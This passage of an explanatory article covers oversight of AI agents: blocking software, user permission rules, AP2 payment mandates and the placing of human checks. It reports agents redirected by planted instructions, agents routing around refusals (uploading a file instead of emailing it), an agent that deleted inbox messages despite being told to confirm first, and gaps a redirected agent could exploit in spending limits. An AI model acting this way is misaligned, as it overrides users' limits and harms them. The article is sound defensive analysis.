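They then tested the recording software without people. Two small language models worked through tasks that contained planted instructions, and carried out a forbidden action in 110 of 240 runs. When the software blocked every action it classified as a violation or couldn't assess, the number fell to 13. Blocking only slightly reduced the number of harmless tasks the agents completed, from 214 to 206 of 240. People and software faced different cases, so the results aren't directly comparable, but blocking an action looks safer than asking someone to approve it when a fixed rule can recognise the violation.

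Detecting violations that involve earlier steps depends on a complete record of those steps. The software normally detected 69 of 80 such violations, but only 16 when it had no record of the earlier steps. With part of the record missing, it detected 51, and the agents completed only 76.7% of harmless tasks because the software blocked whatever it couldn't assess. A company whose agents use many outside services would often have gaps in its record.

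### The same problem as an allowance, in reverse

With a token allowance, the harm can also come after the approval that makes it possible. The holder can object only before any tokens move, so a wallet has to account for the later transfers that the allowance would permit.

In the invoice case, the agent asks for approval only after it has prepared the harm, so the software has to look back at the agent's earlier actions. This is harder than looking up token allowances, because a token contract stores every allowance where anyone can read it, while nobody keeps a comparable public record of what an agent has copied into a file. The software has to build that record itself and may miss copies the agent makes through tools the software doesn't monitor.

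Refusing the last step may not stop the agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents look for another route after a refusal. An agent that can't email report.csv might upload it to a shared folder, so the refusal has to cover the invoice rows as well as the email tool.

### Rules that people set in advance

A user can give an agent standing permission for some actions and forbid others, instead of answering constant prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, of which 7 went beyond what the user had asked for.

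One group approved or refused each action. A second answered only the prompts that a language model forwarded to it. The third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

| | Every action | Model decides when to ask | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
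| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules got the least protection, mainly because they set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the agent asked about. Rules set to "never" blocked all 31 of the unrequested actions they covered.

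The study doesn't establish why this group approved so much. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel that someone had already checked the request. The groups may also have differed from the start, because the researcher, Ting Yan, added participants to the third group after the random assignment.

The categories help explain why people avoided firm rules. "Spend money" covered both the airport ride the user had requested and a $25 lounge pass they hadn't, so neither "allow" nor "never" fitted. A limit on the amount and the payee could have separated the two, and it would have been easier to enforce than a category. When Yan had a language model sort tools into these categories, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered.

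The agent must not be able to override the limit. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her inbox. Cryptocurrency offers firmer limits. The owner can give the agent a separate wallet with a small balance, so it can lose no more than that. Alternatively, a contract account can accept the agent's own key as a second key, but only for payments to listed payees, up to a cap and until an expiry date. The contract enforces these rules whatever the agent claims, like the guards that protect a multisig.

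### Signed mandates for purchases

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, applies the same idea to ordinary purchases. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is now developing the standard. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably stop planted instructions from redirecting an agent, and therefore treats every agent as a possible attacker.

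AP2 relies on mandates, which are signed records of what the user has authorised. A checkout mandate describes the goods and goes to the merchant, while a payment mandate describes the payment and goes to the companies that process it. If the user is present, they approve the final order. Otherwise, they sign limits in advance, and the agent may complete any order within them. PayPal describes an earlier version that used a "cart mandate" when the user was present and an "intent mandate" when they were not.

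A purchase in the user's absence works like this:

1. The agent drafts the limits.
2. A "trusted surface", such as a bank's app, displays them, and the user signs with a fingerprint or another login method. AP2 forbids this software from using a language model.
3. The signed limits include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
4. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the resulting order.
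5. The agent signs a final mandate that contains hashes of the order and of the user's limits.
6. The merchant and the payment companies check the order and payment against the limits. They must reject any type of limit they don't recognise.

The hashes bind the final mandate to one order, so neither the agent nor a thief can attach it to another. But the user never sees that order, so their protection depends on how well the limits describe what they want.

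### The most that $50 a day can lose

A user who wants to let an agent spend $50 a day at three businesses for a week could sign a payment mandate with these limits:

```
payees         a grocer, a pharmacy and a taxi company
per payment    at most 50 USD
frequency      DAILY, at most 7 payments
budget         350 USD in total
dates          7 to 13 December 2026
```

If a redirected agent wasted every payment, the loss would be:

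```
smaller of the budget and (7 payments × 50 USD) = 350 USD
```

With a separate mandate of this kind for each of the three businesses, the agent could spend $50 a day at each one, and the maximum loss would be 3 × $350 = $1,050.

These limits don't quite match what most people mean by "$50 a day". `DAILY` allows one payment a day, so the agent couldn't buy $20 of groceries and a $15 taxi ride on the same day. `ON_DEMAND` allows several, but the budget covers the whole week, so the agent could spend all $350 in the first hour. The user could instead sign seven mandates, each valid for one day with a budget of $50. The user could still lose $350 in total, but if they noticed the problem on the first evening and cancelled the other six, they would lose only $50.

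The budget limits spending only if someone accurately tracks the total spent. AP2 requires the ordinary software around the agent's language model to avoid signing overlapping payments, but it permits payment companies to reject them and does not require it. If the mandate allowed two cards from different companies and each company counted only its own payments, an agent that got past that software might spend the full $350 on each card, for a total of $700. A token contract avoids this problem because it reduces the allowance in the same transaction that moves the tokens.

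AP2 defines the limit per payment in cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50, and its example budget is 1000.00. A developer could easily misread a limit of 5000, meaning $50, as $5,000, much as a wallet can misjudge an amount by assuming the wrong number of decimals.

The list of payees prevents the agent from paying a thief directly, but the agent could still have groceries delivered to the thief's address, because AP2's standard checkout limits cover the merchant and the items but not the delivery address. The user could name the permitted products, but would then have to decide in advance what to buy.

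### Which actions still need a person

Wallet makers and payment firms have chosen different points at which to involve the user:

| System | What the agent can do alone | What a person approves | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger Agent Stack | read balances and draft transactions | moving funds and other sensitive actions | Ledger's hardware device |
| AP2, user present | find goods and fill a cart | the final order and payment | a trusted surface |
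| AP2, user absent | buy within the signed limits | the limits, and any order the merchant sends back | a trusted surface |

SC Media's *Ledger launches open-source toolkit for secure AI agents* (2026) reports that Ledger released its toolkit in July. Ledger's device can also control an agent's access to services such as GitHub. Ledger (2026) summarizes the approach as "Agents propose, you approve, signers enforce". Requiring approval on the device protects the funds if someone takes over the agent's computer, but the user gets more prompts, and a user who can't read the transaction on the device is still signing blind.

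AP2 needs fewer prompts, but its trusted surface can be less independent because the company that supplies the agent may also supply the approval screen, as a separate part of the same app. The user then has to trust the company to keep the two apart. A merchant that can't tell whether an order meets the limits can ask the user to approve the final order. A card issuer can also demand an extra check, as it can for other online purchases.

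PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, is developing a way for merchants, issuers and networks to see what a customer authorised an agent to do. They don't routinely exchange this information today, and a bank without it can't enforce the customer's limits. Visa announced a new version of Visa CLI, its wallet for agents, on 22 November, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026).

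### What a dry run can predict

Transaction simulation relies on a state that anyone can copy and code that always gives the same result. Few of an agent's other actions offer both:

| Action | What a preview can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a file | every line added or removed | what an edited program will do when it runs |
| Running a command | changes to a copy of the files | messages to other computers |
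| Changing a database | the new records, before the software commits or cancels them | later changes by other users, and effects outside the database |
| Changing cloud servers | a plan of what the tool will create, alter or delete | values the provider assigns later, and failures halfway through |
| Sending an email | the text, addresses and attachments | who will read it, forward it or act on it |
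| Buying goods | the item, price and merchant | whether the goods arrive and are as described |

The first four can come close to a wallet's simulation, and some can also limit the approval to the result shown. Terraform, a tool for managing cloud servers, can save its plan and later carry out only that plan, and it rejects the plan if its record of the servers has changed since. An agent's software can likewise apply the exact file edit that it displayed.

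Many agents don't use available previews. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that approval prompts typically show a command rather than its effects on files, and linked such uninformative prompts to 31 of its 290 incident reports. Running the command on a copy and listing the changed files would often give the user much more information.

A dry run can show exactly what email the software will send, but the user has to judge what people will do after they receive it. Spending caps don't help much either, since one email with a customer database attached could do far more damage than wasting $350 on groceries.

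A bad purchase is usually easier to undo than a bad blockchain transaction, because a buyer can often return goods or dispute a card payment, and AP2's signed records provide evidence for such disputes. A user can therefore reasonably let an agent make small purchases without a preview. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts state whether the user can undo an action, so that people can save their attention for actions they can't undo.

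### Fewer and larger approvals

The case against frequent prompts is that people stop reading them, as research on habituation has found for other warnings. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a wish to keep working rather than growing trust. If so, an agent that asks for permanent permission after ten approvals is wrong to treat them as evidence of trust.

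Many products therefore sort actions before asking for approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which software blocks the most dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and asks a person about the rest. It classifies actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it.

Fewer prompts don't automatically make people more careful. In Yan's study, the language model showed one group only 10 of the 18 actions, including all 7 unrequested ones, so that group should have refused 70% of its prompts. People who saw all 18 actions approved slightly fewer of the unrequested ones, even though these made up a much smaller share of their prompts. A single short session can't measure the fatigue that builds up over weeks, but the results give no sign that removing harmless prompts is enough.

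Checking only at the end is also a problem, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. If each step of a ten-step task has a 90% chance of being right, the whole task has only a 35% chance. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model that places checks where they should save the most time, comparing the time a check takes with the time a user would need to find a mistake, correct it and wait for the agent to redo the work.

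In one study, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. People finished 13.54% faster with checks at points chosen by a model than with a single check at the end, and 81% preferred the extra checks. In an earlier trial with eight people, the most common error was a mismatch between an agent's log and its actions. One log recorded a click on 4 July when the agent had selected 9 July. Checks therefore need to show the real state of the work, as approval cards do for single actions.

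The agents in the main experiment made honest mistakes, and people could correct all of them. But if a person reviews a task after the agent has sent the invoice rows, they can't get the rows back. The review has to come just before the first irreversible step, and it can cover all the reversible steps before it.

Hossain and colleagues' timings suggest that this needn't take longer. A decision with CCL took about twice as long as one with a short description, so one full review saves time if it replaces three or more short prompts. Nobody has tested whether people would still read that review as carefully after months of use.
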